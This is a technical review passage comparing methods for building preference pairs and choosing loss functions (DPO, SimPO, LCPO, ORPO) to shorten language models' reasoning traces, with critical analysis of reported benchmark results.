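### How much the correctness label contributes

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer than these experiments to changing only the correctness label. They sampled traces from Nemotron-4B for 3,500 mathematics problems and built four sets of preference pairs, one for each combination of right and wrong answers, including a set that preferred wrong answers to right ones. They then trained a larger model, Nemotron-8B, on each set with DPO.

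| Chosen | Rejected | Mathematics | Science and other STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | About 71.1% | About 56.7% |
| Correct | Incorrect | 73.0% | 57.26% |
| Correct | Correct | Between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.72% |
| Incorrect | Correct | Between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.63% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 71.9% | 57.09% |

All four sets raised the average mathematics score, including the one that preferred wrong answers. The usual order scored highest, but only 1.1 points above the worst. On STEM questions, the two sets that rejected wrong answers did slightly better than the two that rejected right ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that correctness contributes to what the model learns but doesn't dominate it, and that much of the rest comes from the quality of the reasoning.

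The first half of that conclusion fits the data, but the differences are small enough that chance could explain part of them. The mathematics score is an average over seven benchmarks, and the standard error of the difference between two of these averages could be as high as about one point.

The gain from preferring incorrect traces is harder to accept, because they presumably contain worse reasoning on average, and preferring them should teach worse reasoning. If accuracy rises whichever answer the trainer prefers, the shared part of the gain probably doesn't depend on the direction of the preference. One possible cause is the choice of checkpoint. The researchers kept the best-performing version of each model from shortly before training converged. If they judged performance on the test benchmarks, this gave the models trained on all four sets an advantage over the original model.

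The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also low, at a tenth of the rate that both NovaSky and Yang and colleagues used for preference training. Stronger training to prefer wrong traces over right ones might well do harm.

A separate experiment gives more direct support for the importance of reasoning quality. The researchers took 16,500 pairs in which the chosen trace came from s1-32B, a fairly strong reasoning model, and the rejected one from the much weaker s1-3B. A judge model rated every trace from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

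- factuality, meaning that the trace uses the values and conditions in the problem;
- strategy coherence, or whether the overall plan suits the problem;
- step coherence, or whether each step follows from the one before;
- computational precision;
- signal-to-noise, which falls when a trace is redundant or digresses.

For each quality, they trained on the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the largest difference in ratings. Training on 5,000 pairs matched and sometimes exceeded the results of training on all 16,500. On hard mathematics, for example, the full set gave 60% accuracy, and every 5,000-pair set came within 0.65 points of that. Even 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.3 points over the original model. Selecting pairs by step coherence was the most consistently effective.

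The paper reports no comparison with 5,000 randomly selected pairs, so perhaps any 5,000 would have done about as well. The result is also hard to credit to step coherence in particular, because the 1,000 pairs selected for it overlapped by 87% with those selected for strategy coherence. The experiment also does not control for correctness. On MATH-500, s1-32B scores 92.6% and s1-3B scores 61.0%, so the chosen answer must have been right much more often than the rejected one.

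The same applies to the paper's finding that pairs from s1-7B and s1-3B worked about as well as DeepSeek-R1 pairs with checked answers. Nobody checked the weaker models' answers, but s1-7B is right more often than s1-3B, so knowing which model wrote a trace provides a rough correctness label.

The main limitation for length-based pairs is that Lee and colleagues didn't order their pairs by length or report how long the traces were before or after training. If their correct traces were shorter than their incorrect ones, as is usually the case, the correct-over-incorrect set mostly favoured shorter traces and the reversed set longer ones. Comparing the two sets then mixes the effect of correctness with that of length. Plain DPO's sensitivity to length, which *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) also describes, could add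 to the problem.

The poor results from incorrect-incorrect pairs are therefore weak evidence about DAST, which always prefers the longer of two incorrect traces. Likewise, the success of correct-over-incorrect pairs doesn't show whether it is better to reject a long incorrect trace or a short one.

### Varying the length on each side

The most direct test of that question comes from reinforcement learning. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *BPPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. The model answered each question 16 times, and training then used just one correct and one incorrect answer, making the first more likely and the second less likely. The researchers compared five ways of picking the two answers:

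| Correct answer used | Incorrect answer used | Equivalent in the example | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Any of the 16 pairs | 76.8% | 248 |
| Shortest | Shortest | 600 over 500 | 76.6% | 159 |
| Longest | Longest | 2,500 over 4,096 | 75.5% | 297 |
| Longest | Shortest | 2,500 over 500 | 74.5% | 493 |
| Shortest | Longest | 600 over 4,096 | 39.8% | 117 |

Pairing the shortest correct answer with the longest incorrect one nearly halved accuracy. Pairing it with the shortest incorrect one produced answers only about 40 tokens longer, but accuracy was almost as high as with random selection. Zhao and colleagues explain that this second pairing rewards concise reasoning while penalising concise mistakes, which keeps the model from collapsing into very short answers. Pairing the longest correct answer with the shortest incorrect one made answers twice as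 long as random selection did and didn't improve accuracy.

That result is a clear reason for caution about rejecting only long wrong traces, as Kimi k1.5's recipe does with its incorrect samples. But the collapse may depend on the training method. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers as it changes, so each round can reward even shorter answers. A fixed set of preference pairs can't keep shifting toward shorter answers in this way. Hong and colleagues' medium-question pairs were such a set, and training on them shortened a 7B model's traces with almost no loss of accuracy on MATH-500. The model in Zhao and colleagues' experiment also wrote only a few hundred tokens per answer, so it had much less unnecessary reasoning to cut.

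## Pairs built by cutting, branching or merging traces

The pairs described so far compare whole traces, so they don't identify which steps are wasted. Training a model to prefer the 600-token trace to the 2,500-token one lowers the probability of everything in the longer trace, including the sound steps that led to its correct answer. The two traces may also use different methods, in which case there is no specific set of 1,900 extra tokens to remove. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticizes most length-reduction methods for treating all steps as equally valuable. It finds that longer traces contain a smaller share of useful steps.

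Several methods work on parts of traces. Some keep the opening of a trace fixed and compare two endings. Others delete segments from a trace or join pieces of different traces.

### A worked example of branching

Consider again the equation x = √(11 − 2x) + 4, whose only solution is 5. Suppose a model solves it in this invented trace of 1,600 tokens:

| Tokens | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 1–300 | Squares both sides and finds x = 1 or x = 5 |
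| 301–450 | Substitutes both values, rejects 1 and concludes that x = 5 |
| 451–1,000 | Writes "Alternatively", sketches the graphs and gets 5 again |
| 1,001–1,600 | Substitutes once more and writes up the answer |

Only a short statement of the answer is needed after token 450. To build a branching pair, a researcher keeps the first 450 tokens as a fixed prefix and has the model write eight new endings from there. If six of them are correct and the shortest of those is 80 tokens long, the researcher labels that ending as preferred and the original 1,150-token ending as rejected.

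Under DPO, the shared prefix drops out of the comparison. If p is the prefix and y the ending, then

$$\log \pi(p, y \mid x) = \log \pi(p \mid x) + \log \pi(y \mid x, p).$$

The first term on the right is the same for both traces, so it cancels when DPO subtracts one reward from the other. It doesn't cancel if a trainer applies SimPO to the whole traces, because SimPO averages over 530 tokens in the chosen trace and 1,600 in the rejected one. Each prefix token then has about three times as much weight in the chosen trace, so training also makes the prefix more likely. Treating the prefix as part of the prompt avoids this side effect.

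The cut point matters a lot. Suppose the researcher cuts at token 300 instead, before the model has substituted the two values. Four of the eight new endings answer "1 and 5", which is wrong. Three check both values and take at least 200 tokens each. The last picks 5 without giving a reason, in 50 tokens. A rule that prefers the shortest correct ending would choose this lucky guess over the original ending, which contains the check. The pair would then train the model to skip the check that prevents a confident error.

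### Branching where confidence is low and unstable

Yuan and colleagues developed LoCo to find points like token 450 automatically. They sampled three traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for each of 14,027 mathematics questions and kept the shortest correct one. Each paragraph counts as a step. LoCo then builds pairs in four stages:

1. It computes each step's confidence cᵢ, which is the probability of the model's most likely next token, averaged over the step. It also computes the volatility, (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁)²/4. It flags a step if its confidence is in the lowest quarter and its volatility in the highest quarter.
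2. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, judges whether the next step is redundant, necessary or a statement of the final answer. LoCo keeps only the points where the next step is redundant.
3. The original model writes eight new endings from each remaining point, and LoCo takes the shortest correct one.
4. That ending becomes the chosen response for DPO, and the original ending becomes the rejected one.

The screen combines two signals because either one alone can occur in sound reasoning. Low confidence may mean the problem is hard at that point, and a sudden change may mean the model has moved on to a new part of the solution. In the two example traces the paper prints in full, all eight flagged steps come after the first correct answer. However, three are only linking phrases in the middle of a check, such as "Simplify:" and "Which is:", so the screen may partly be detecting short phrases that the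 model could have worded in many ways.

One pair from the training data comes from a question about which day of the week July 14, 2030 is, if July 3 is a Wednesday. After 28 steps the model has found the answer, Sunday, by arithmetic, by listing the days and by modular arithmetic. The model looks for another method in the original ending, which runs to 986 tokens. The chosen ending states that several methods agree and gives the solution in 212 tokens.

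LoCo shortened output by 41.7% to 45.4% on five mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was almost unchanged on MATH-500 and rose by 3.3 points on AIME 2024. The AIME gain is eight more correct attempts out of 240, so it could be chance. Still, the results show no sign of the losses on hard questions that training on pairs of whole correct traces sometimes causes. Output also became 23.4% to 36.3% shorter on three programming benchmarks, although the training data contained only mathematics. Accuracy held steady on the easiest of these and rose on the other two.

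To see which parts of the method matter, Yuan and colleagues trained several variants:

| Training pairs | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90.3%, 6,285 tokens | 50.8%, 13,493 tokens | 37.9%, 15,134 tokens |
| Shortest over longest whole trace | 90.9%, 5,957 | 54.2%, 12,002 | 40.4%, 12,740 |
| Random cuts | 88.4%, 3,679 | 48.3%, 7,880 | 38.8%, 9,151 |
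| Random cuts, positioned as in LoCo | 89.7%, 3,570 | 50.0%, 7,576 | 35.8%, 8,683 |
| LoCo's cuts, endings by GPT-5.4 | 90.6%, 4,083 | 52.9%, 9,204 | 39.6%, 9,690 |
| LoCo | 91.6%, 3,663 | 54.2%, 7,364 | 40.4%, 8,291 |

Random cuts shortened traces almost as much as LoCo's cuts did, so most of the reduction seems to come from preferring the shortest of eight endings, regardless of where those endings begin. LoCo's cuts appear to protect accuracy. Over both years of AIME, LoCo gave 227 correct answers in 480 attempts, compared with 213 for the original model and 205 to 209 for random or evenly spaced cuts. Differences of this size are suggestive but not conclusive.

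The whole-trace pairs saved far fewer tokens, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that effective compression depends on finding where to compress. That conclusion is too strong, because Hong and colleagues shortened the same model's output by 44% to 65% using whole-trace pairs and a different loss. Yuan and colleagues' whole-trace variant may have saved less because plain DPO works badly on such pairs, and it may also have had fewer pairs to learn from. It matched LoCo's accuracy on both years of AIME, so the table shows only that local pairs saved more tokens in this set-up, not that they are safer.

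LoCo's precision also requires extra computation. It keeps up to ten points per trace and samples eight endings from each point, which can mean 80 endings per question, in addition to running the judge. Hong and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question and needed no judge.

### Branching where the model changes approach

Peng and colleagues cut traces where the model switches to a new line of reasoning. Their method, SteadyThought, starts with 1,051 traces from each model on competition problems and splits each trace into "thoughts". A new thought begins when a paragraph opens with a phrase such as "alternatively" or "another way", or when the model is very uncertain about its next token on both sides of a paragraph break. The researchers set the uncertainty threshold separately for each model, so that at least 80% of the detected breaks in a sample of 60 responses were real changes of direction.

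They then test whether each thought was worth finishing. The model receives the question and that one thought and must continue from there to an answer, while the software makes words such as "wait", "but" and "however" almost impossible to write. If the answer is right, this continuation becomes the chosen response, and everything that followed the thought in the original trace becomes the rejected one. They apply the SimPO loss only to these two continuations.

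Leaving out the earlier thoughts saves memory, but a thought that relies on an earlier result may then fail the test only because that result is missing. The test also differs from normal use, where the model's context includes all its earlier thoughts when it either continues the current thought or switches to another.

Peng and colleagues call the fault underthinking because the model abandons a promising idea too soon, as QwQ-32B-Preview did with the ellipse-like equations. If it had finished its first approach, it would have developed that idea further and written much less overall, so correcting underthinking can shorten traces.

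The name fits only some of the pairs, though. In the invented trace, the model has already solved the equation when it writes "Alternatively". The forced continuation would presumably state that the answer is 5, and the rejected ending would be a redundant check, which is overthinking. SteadyThought tests only whether the model can get from a thought to the right answer, so it treats this case the same way as one where the model abandons a half-finished approach. It probably reduces both faults. After training, the models also wrote less and switched thoughts less often on problems they had solved before training.

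The paper's headline saving of up to 63.8% comes from Qwen3-8B on grade-school problems. On AIME 2024, the hardest benchmark, the four main models saved only 16% to 33%. They also became more accurate there, but the limit of 14,336 tokens per answer favoured short traces. The untrained models averaged 9,000 to 11,300 tokens on AIME, so many of their attempts must have hit the limit. In the paper's example, the original Qwen3-8B reaches the limit without answering, while the trained version answers correctly after 7,413 tokens.

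The largest gain is also doubtful. Qwen3-8B improved by 11.4 points on programming problems, which accounts for most of its average gain of 4 points. But a competing method that only made words that signal a switch less likely raised the score by 9.3 points with almost no change in length, so the original score may have been unusually low.

Results for Qwen3-8B also vary considerably with the details of how the researchers find the switches:

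| Qwen3-8B, version | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4%, 4,724 tokens | 62.1%, 10,895 tokens |
| SteadyThought, threshold 1.3 (main result) | 93.4%, 2,139 | 64.6%, 7,640 |
| Threshold 1.0 | 92.6%, 3,458 | 62.9%, 9,623 |
| Threshold 1.6 | 92.6%, 3,548 | 62.9%, 9,754 |
| Uncertainty signal only | 93.4%, 3,528 | 63.3%, 9,712 |
| Phrases only | 93.0%, 3,642 | 62.9%, 9,685 |
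| Whole traces with SimPO | 93.6%, 2,908 | 60.8%, 9,151 |

The paper describes the method as not highly sensitive to the threshold, which is fair for accuracy. For length, the main result is an outlier. A threshold of 1.3 saves 55% of tokens on MATH-500, while the thresholds on either side save about 26%. There is no obvious reason why 1.3 should work so much better, so the main run may have been lucky. The whole-trace version, which appends the forced continuation to everything the model had written before it, saves more tokens than every local version except the main one.

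The evidence for local pairs is better at 1.5B parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 4,385 tokens on MATH-500 before training, 4,049 after training on whole traces, and between 2,691 and 2,987 after training on local pairs, across the three thresholds tested.

Building SteadyThought's pairs took 45 to 105 million generated tokens per model, not counting the original traces, and produced 1,757 to 2,054 pairs. Hong and colleagues' sampling for the 7B model comes to roughly 155 million tokens, so branching doesn't necessarily take more tokens than sampling whole traces. Only about one thought in eight yields a usable pair for SteadyThought. A judge model estimated that 8% of the discarded thoughts might have led to a solution.

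### Deleting parts of a trace

An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely*, edited traces instead of comparing two endings. They first looked for the point where the trace contained enough reasoning for the model to answer. They split each trace at words such as "Wait" and, after each segment, inserted a sentence that prompted a final answer and was worded as a sudden realization. They sampled ten short completions at each point and cut the trace at the first point where all ten gave the right answer. In the invented trace, the cut would probably fall at token 450, but it would fall at token 300 if the model always guessed 5.

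After the cut, they added the sentence "Hmm, I think this is enough to derive the final answer", had the model finish four times, and kept the shortest correct ending. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then marked segments that added nothing, were harmfully wrong or were off topic. The researchers deleted a marked segment only if the model could still reach the right answer without it. The edited trace became the chosen response, and the longest unedited trace for the same question the rejected one. The loss therefore compares whole traces, even though the edits are local.

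This procedure can also repair wrong traces, because a model sometimes reaches a point from which it would answer correctly but then continues to a wrong answer. Cutting and editing turned 15.6% of wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into right ones, and 7.8% of those from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. A trainer can then build pairs with a correct chosen response for some questions that have no correct samples. For those questions, DAST can only prefer a longer wrong answer. Some repairs may be lucky guesses, because if no point passes the ten-out-of-ten test, the procedure keeps the whole trace and accepts a correct ending from any of the four attempts.

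An and colleagues trained both 1.5B models with SimPO on up to two pairs per question. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B improved from 58.3% to 70.3% on AMC 2023, while its average output length fell from 5,339 tokens to 3,377. On AIME 2024 it improved from 21.4% to 28.0%, and its average output length fell from 7,359 tokens to 5,877.

These accuracy gains are weak evidence of better reasoning, because the researchers capped every answer at 8,192 tokens. When Hong and colleagues tested the same model without this training and with a much higher token limit, it scored slightly higher on both competitions than the trained model did here, but used about three times as many tokens. Training on edited traces therefore seems to have let the model reach its usual accuracy with far fewer tokens, rather than improving its ability by the 12 points that the paper's abstract might suggest. DeepScaleR, whose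 answers were already shorter before training, gained only 0.6 points on AMC and 1.7 on AIME 2024.

The method outperformed simpler editing under the same limit. Training on traces cut after the first correct solution and one check, as Chen and colleagues proposed, gave 68.9% on AMC with 4,167 tokens. The paper includes no model trained on traces with only the early cut or only the deletions, so it is unclear which edit produced the advantage.

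The DeepSeek model's output also became shorter in other subjects. On samples of 100 questions each, it shrank by 57% in law, 29% in chemistry and 32% in engineering, and accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the original.

### Merging several traces

ChainPrune, a method from Pan and colleagues, combines parts of different traces to look for a better one than any the model wrote in a single attempt. Different traces for one question often contain equivalent steps. If one trace reaches such a step quickly and another finishes quickly from there, joining the start of the first to the end of the second gives a shorter solution than either.

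ChainPrune starts with the shortest of 16 traces and treats its steps as the trunk of a tree. It converts each step of every other trace into a vector and compares it with the steps already in the tree. When two vectors are similar enough, it tests the match by replacing the trace's step with the one from the tree. It accepts the match if the replacement doesn't increase the model's uncertainty by more than a small tolerance. It then attaches the rest of that trace to the tree as a new branch. A trace without a match becomes a separate branch from the root.

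Suppose one trace for the invented equation finds the two candidates by token 300, while another takes 700 tokens to find them but then checks them and answers in 120 more. ChainPrune could join the first trace's opening to the second trace's ending to produce a 420-token solution. It then picks the chosen and rejected paths from the finished tree by the rules described earlier. The rejected path can also be an incorrect one that is longer than the chosen path in both tokens and steps.

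The uncertainty test can miss gaps in the joined path's argument. It checks the replaced step in the context of the trace that supplies the ending, with all the earlier steps present, but the joined path drops those steps. If the ending uses a variable or result defined only in the dropped steps, the argument has a gap even though the path still ends with the right answer. Pan and colleagues support merging by observing that the model mostly attends to recent tokens, which makes such gaps less likely but doesn't rule them out.

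ChainPrune raised the 7B model's accuracy on all five benchmarks, including from 54.8% to 58.3% on AIME 2024 and from 31.3% to 35.0% on LiveCodeBench. Correct answers became 22% to 42% shorter. On MATH-500, the average length of all answers, correct and wrong, fell from 4,621 tokens to 2,643. The 1.5B model also improved on all four benchmarks the paper reports for it.

Merging explains only a little of this. When Pan and colleagues applied the same loss to Kimi k1.5's pairs of whole, unmerged traces, accuracy was 0.2 points lower than ChainPrune's on MATH-500 and 2.5 points lower on AIME 2024. ChainPrune's correct answers were 6% to 9% shorter, and part of that difference may come from its stricter choice of rejected traces.

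In the paper, three language models also assessed the quality of individual steps on MATH-500, and people settled disagreements. The number of faulty steps fell by 58%, ineffective attempts at reflection by 62% and redundant steps by 66%. But the trained model also wrote about half as many steps. If both ways of counting steps are comparable, the share of steps that were faulty fell by only about 15%, and the share that were redundant by about 30%.

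Another method, ReCUT, merges models instead of traces. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training one model on pairs that rank the shortest correct trace above the longest incorrect one, and a second on pairs meant to reduce length. ReCUT then interpolates between the two models' weights, so the trainer can adjust the balance between accuracy and brevity after training without building new pairs.

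### Judges that know too much

Cutting and deleting both require deciding which reasoning is unnecessary, and a language model often makes that decision. LoCo prompts its judge model to check whether an earlier stage correctly labelled a step as overthinking. Every candidate step has this label, which may bias the judge towards agreeing. Yuan and colleagues report no comparison with human judgments. They also don't test the confidence screen without the judge, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

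An and colleagues' judge has a different advantage over the model in training, because its prompt includes the correct answer. This can make a failed attempt look useless, even if it helped the model rule something out. An and colleagues instruct the judge to keep partial insights, and the correct answer must still be reachable after each deletion. These rules don't protect a check, because in the invented trace, a model that has found both candidates may still pick 5 without the substitution.

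Confidence could replace the judge entirely. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) does this in reinforcement learning by giving no credit to low-confidence steps in correct traces. The paper reports reasoning 16.3% shorter and accuracy 0.86 points higher than the strongest competing length-aware method. But low-confidence steps can also be difficult steps that a solution needs, which is why LoCo also uses a judge.

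### Text that the model would not write

Editing loses some of the benefit of training a model on its own traces. LoCo shortened traces by 42% to 45% when it used the model's own endings, but by only 32% to 36% when GPT-5.4 wrote them. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the foreign style gave a weaker training signal. That is plausible, but each of the model's own endings was the shortest correct one of eight, so they may also have been shorter than GPT-5.4's.

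The model itself generates SteadyThought's endings, but with certain words suppressed. These include "check", "verify", "now" and "maybe" as well as words that signal a switch. The chosen endings therefore contain less explicit checking than the model would normally do, and a model could learn to avoid the words instead of learning when to persist. Peng and colleagues tested this on Chinese mathematics questions after training only in English. Output still became 38% shorter for the 1.5B model and 58% shorter for Qwen3-8B, and accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points, so the models learned more than a list of English words to avoid.

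In *MCPO*, Yang, Shu and colleagues (2026) edited traces more drastically, using models that reason about images. They replaced each step that depended little on the image with a placeholder token and trained the models to prefer the edited trace to the original. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking then wrote 43% to 70% less on four benchmarks, with accuracy within a point of the original model's. But when the researchers kept the placeholder's internal representation fixed during training, accuracy on a visual mathematics benchmark fell from 71.8% to 52.0%, and the traces shrank to 106 tokens on average.

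The rule for choosing steps may also remove too much, since a line of algebra can be essential without depending on the image. Accuracy fell from 53.2% to between 47.4% and 49.0% on medium-difficulty questions in MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images. It rose on the hardest questions, so the overall average doesn't show the loss.

### Prefixes that always lead to the right answer

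LoCo takes its prefixes from correct traces. Both endings in each pair are correct, and the shorter one is always preferred. Yuan and colleagues say that LoCo teaches a model when to continue and when to conclude, but the data contain no pair in which continuing is the better choice. The model can learn when to continue only indirectly, because training does not target some states.

SteadyThought has a similar gap. It keeps a thought only if the model can complete it successfully, so no pair rewards abandoning a bad idea. A model trained on these pairs could learn to always stay with its current approach.

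Peng and colleagues tested whether training had made models persist blindly by giving them an opening that a judge had classified as the wrong direction. If it had, the models should have recovered less often after training. The 1.5B model's success rate instead rose from 13.2% to 20.3% and Qwen3-8B's from 23.5% to 26.6%, and their continuations were about 30% shorter. The length limit may also have contributed to these gains, if the untrained models often ran out of tokens while searching. Even so, the result is reasonable evidence that the training did not destroy the ability to change course.

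A trainer could also address the gap with the endings LoCo discards. At token 300 of the invented trace, four of the eight endings answered "1 and 5", and three checked the candidates first. Preferring a longer ending that includes this check over a shorter one that skips it would reward further reasoning where stopping leads to an error. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier method, Step-DPO, that contrasts correct and erroneous endings from the same prefix. Combining such pairs with LoCo's would give the model examples of both stopping and continuing, though none of these papers tests that combination.

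## Loss functions for length pairs, and online reinforcement learning as the alternative

The choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of pairs. Hong and colleagues trained the same 7B model on the same correct-correct pairs with several losses, and the average length of its MATH-500 traces fell by 9% to 52%, depending on the loss. The losses differ in how much weight they give each token and whether they require the chosen trace to become more likely.

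### How both traces can become less likely

DPO and SimPO depend only on the gap between the two rewards, so either loss can improve while the model becomes less likely to write the chosen trace. Pan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, attribute this to "gradient entanglement". Let g_w be the gradient of the chosen trace's log-probability, meaning the change in the model's weights that would raise it fastest, and let g_l be the same for the rejected trace. A small DPO step moves the weights along g_w − g_l, so the two log-probabilities change roughly in proportion to

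$$\Delta \log \pi_w \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

The dot product g_w · g_l is large when a change that makes one trace more likely also does so for the other. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the gap widens whenever g_w and g_l differ. But both traces can become less likely. If ‖g_w‖² = 4, ‖g_l‖² = 9 and g_w · g_l = 5, the chosen trace's log-probability falls by 1 unit and the rejected trace's by 4.

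This happens whenever the dot product lies between ‖g_w‖² and a larger ‖g_l‖². Pairs that prefer the shorter trace easily meet that condition. Both traces answer the same question in the same model's style, so the dot product tends to be large. The rejected trace is also longer, so its gradient sums over more tokens, which tends to make ‖g_l‖² larger.

Suppose that the 600-token trace in the eight-trace example checks its answer once and the 2,500-token trace checks it three times in similar words. DPO gives every token equal weight, so it pushes that kind of check up once and down three times. The model becomes less likely to check its answer, even where the chosen trace does so. SimPO divides by length, so the upward push is 1/600 and the downward push 3/2,500, which leaves a small net increase. (An opening that both traces share word for word still cancels under DPO.)

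Pan and colleagues tracked 1,000 pairs during training. Under DPO, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected traces both fell in 75.4% of pairs and both rose in 21.2%. The chosen trace became more likely and the rejected one less likely in only the remaining 3.4%. SimPO did better, but both probabilities still moved in the same direction in 85.6% of pairs.

They attribute the drop in accuracy under plain DPO to the falling probabilities. That is plausible, but the counts don't show how far the probabilities fell, and a model may solve a problem just as well with a short trace in different words. The concern is that when both traces become less likely, some other text becomes more likely, and the pair doesn't determine what that text is.

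Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, found a milder form of the problem when training on a different kind of pair. They had a stronger model correct Qwen3-8B's wrong answers with as few edits as possible, then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the corrected versions. Late in DPO training, the chosen answers' rewards stopped growing while the rejected answers' rewards fell steeply. Their solution scores the two answers separately, with the loss −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l), where r_w and r_l are the DPO rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. The first term shrinks only if the chosen answer becomes more likely. They did not test this loss on length pairs.

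### The LCPO loss

Hong and colleagues derived their loss, Length Controlled Preference Optimization, from the NLL term. Let p be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big).$$

If every token has probability 0.8, then p is 0.8 whatever the length. The NLL term, averaged over tokens, is −log p for the chosen response. Since σ(log(p/(1 − p))) = p, one can also write it as

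$$-\log p_w = -\log \sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - 0\Big).$$

This is a Bradley–Terry loss whose reward is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The chosen response competes with an imaginary opponent whose reward is always zero, which corresponds to p = 0.5, and the rejected response plays no part. LCPO replaces the zero with the rejected response's log-odds:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LCPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big)\Big].$$

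(The paper's main formula omits the leading minus sign.) The first term inside σ rewards the model for making the chosen trace likely, and the second penalises it for making the rejected trace likely. Like SimPO, LCPO averages over tokens, which keeps length itself out of the reward, and uses no reference model. It lacks SimPO's margin γ, so the loss becomes small sooner once the chosen trace scores higher than the rejected one.

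The log-odds also magnify small differences between likely responses. If p is 0.80 for the chosen trace and 0.78 for the rejected one, their average log-probabilities differ by 0.025 but their log-odds differ by 0.12. The slope of the log-odds with respect to log p is 1/(1 − p), which is 5 at p = 0.8 and 20 at p = 0.95, whereas SimPO's slope is the constant β. LCPO still depends only on the difference between the two traces' log-odds, so in principle the chosen trace's probability can fall too. The paper doesn't report whether it did.

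LCPO is an earlier loss, ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization), without its negative log-likelihood (NLL) term.

LCPO's results held steady when Hong and colleagues multiplied the loss by weights from 0.1 to 100, but this is limited evidence for their claim that the method is free of tuning. They used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so a constant multiplier mostly cancels out. In ORPO, the weight sets the balance between two terms, so changing it has a real effect.

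### Six losses on one dataset

The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B after 50 training steps on pairs from easy questions. SimPER is a variant that compares p_w and p_l without the logarithm or σ.

| Loss | Learning rate | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 92.2%, 4,223 tokens | 91.8%, 1,677 tokens |
| Fine-tuning on chosen traces | 0.00001 | 91.0%, 3,844 (−9%) | 89.4%, 805 (−52%) |
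| DPO | 0.000005 | 92.0%, 2,823 (−33%) | 92.8%, 1,059 (−37%) |
| SimPO | 0.0000005 | 91.8%, 3,750 (−11%) | 92.9%, 1,687 (+1%) |
| SimPER | 0.0000005 | 91.8%, 3,832 (−9%) | 92.2%, 1,629 (−3%) |
| ORPO | 0.000005 | 91.2%, 3,137 (−26%) | 91.4%, 988 (−41%) |
| LCPO | 0.000005 | 91.4%, 2,033 (−52%) | 93.0%, 796 (−53%) |

(The paper gives 9.97% for fine-tuning on MATH-500, but its own token counts work out at 8.97%.)

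LCPO shortened traces the most on both benchmarks, and its accuracy on MATH-500 was only three questions below DPO's. The comparison with SimPO is much less fair, because SimPO and SimPER were trained at a tenth of the learning rate used for DPO and LCPO. They were the only preference losses that barely changed the model, possibly because the learning rate was too low for so few steps. Other teams, including Chen and colleagues, have shortened traces substantially with SimPO. DPO and LCPO had the same learning rate, so the difference between 33% and 52% is better evidence for LCPO.

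### Does an NLL term help or hinder?

Pan and colleagues also compared losses on fixed sets of pairs, using the same 7B model but far more training questions. They counted tokens only in correct answers.

| Pairs | Loss | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 54.8%, 7,346 tokens | 92.4%, 3,709 tokens |
| Kimi k1.5 recipe | DPO | 51.3%, 6,144 | 90.4%, 2,777 |
| Kimi k1.5 recipe | DPO + NLL | 55.8%, 6,077 | 92.8%, 2,373 |
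| DAST | SimPO | 53.8%, 6,909 | 91.8%, 3,264 |
| DAST | DPO + NLL | 58.3%, 6,188 | 92.8%, 2,572 |

Both switches to DPO with an NLL term added 22 correct answers in 480 attempts on AIME. Either gain alone could be due to chance, but accuracy also rose on MATH-500 both times. Correct answers also became shorter. Only the Kimi comparison isolates the NLL term, because the DAST comparison also replaces SimPO with DPO. The paper doesn't give the weight of the NLL term, so the result is hard to reproduce.

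These results seem to contradict Hong and colleagues, who argue that NLL gets in the way of learning a length preference. Their reasoning is that a preference loss is nearly satisfied once one trace is clearly ahead of the other, whereas −log p gets close to zero only when p is close to 1. They take 0.993 as the threshold, a very high average for token probabilities. The NLL term therefore keeps pulling the model towards the exact wording of a few hundred traces. (The paper overstates this by requiring the product of 1,000 token probabilities to exceed 0.993, which doesn't follow from its own definition of p.)

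Lin and Han provide some support for this. In ordinary fine-tuning, an example keeps its full weight however well the model already fits it. With a DPO-style reward, the weight drops below 1/20,000 once the reward reaches 10. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the corrected answers, it became steadily worse at following instructions, while DPO on the same data did not cause this decline. Training only on the chosen answers also made the rejected ones more likely, because the two shared most of their text. The same could happen with length pairs, since a long trace usually contains many of the steps in a short one.

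The best experimental evidence on the other side comes from comparing ORPO with LCPO, which differ only in the NLL term. ORPO shortened MATH-500 traces by 26% and LCPO by 52%. ORPO's results improved when Hong and colleagues increased the weight on its preference term, and approached LCPO's at a weight of about 10. The main comparison used a weight of 0.2, so the NLL term had five times the weight of the preference term.

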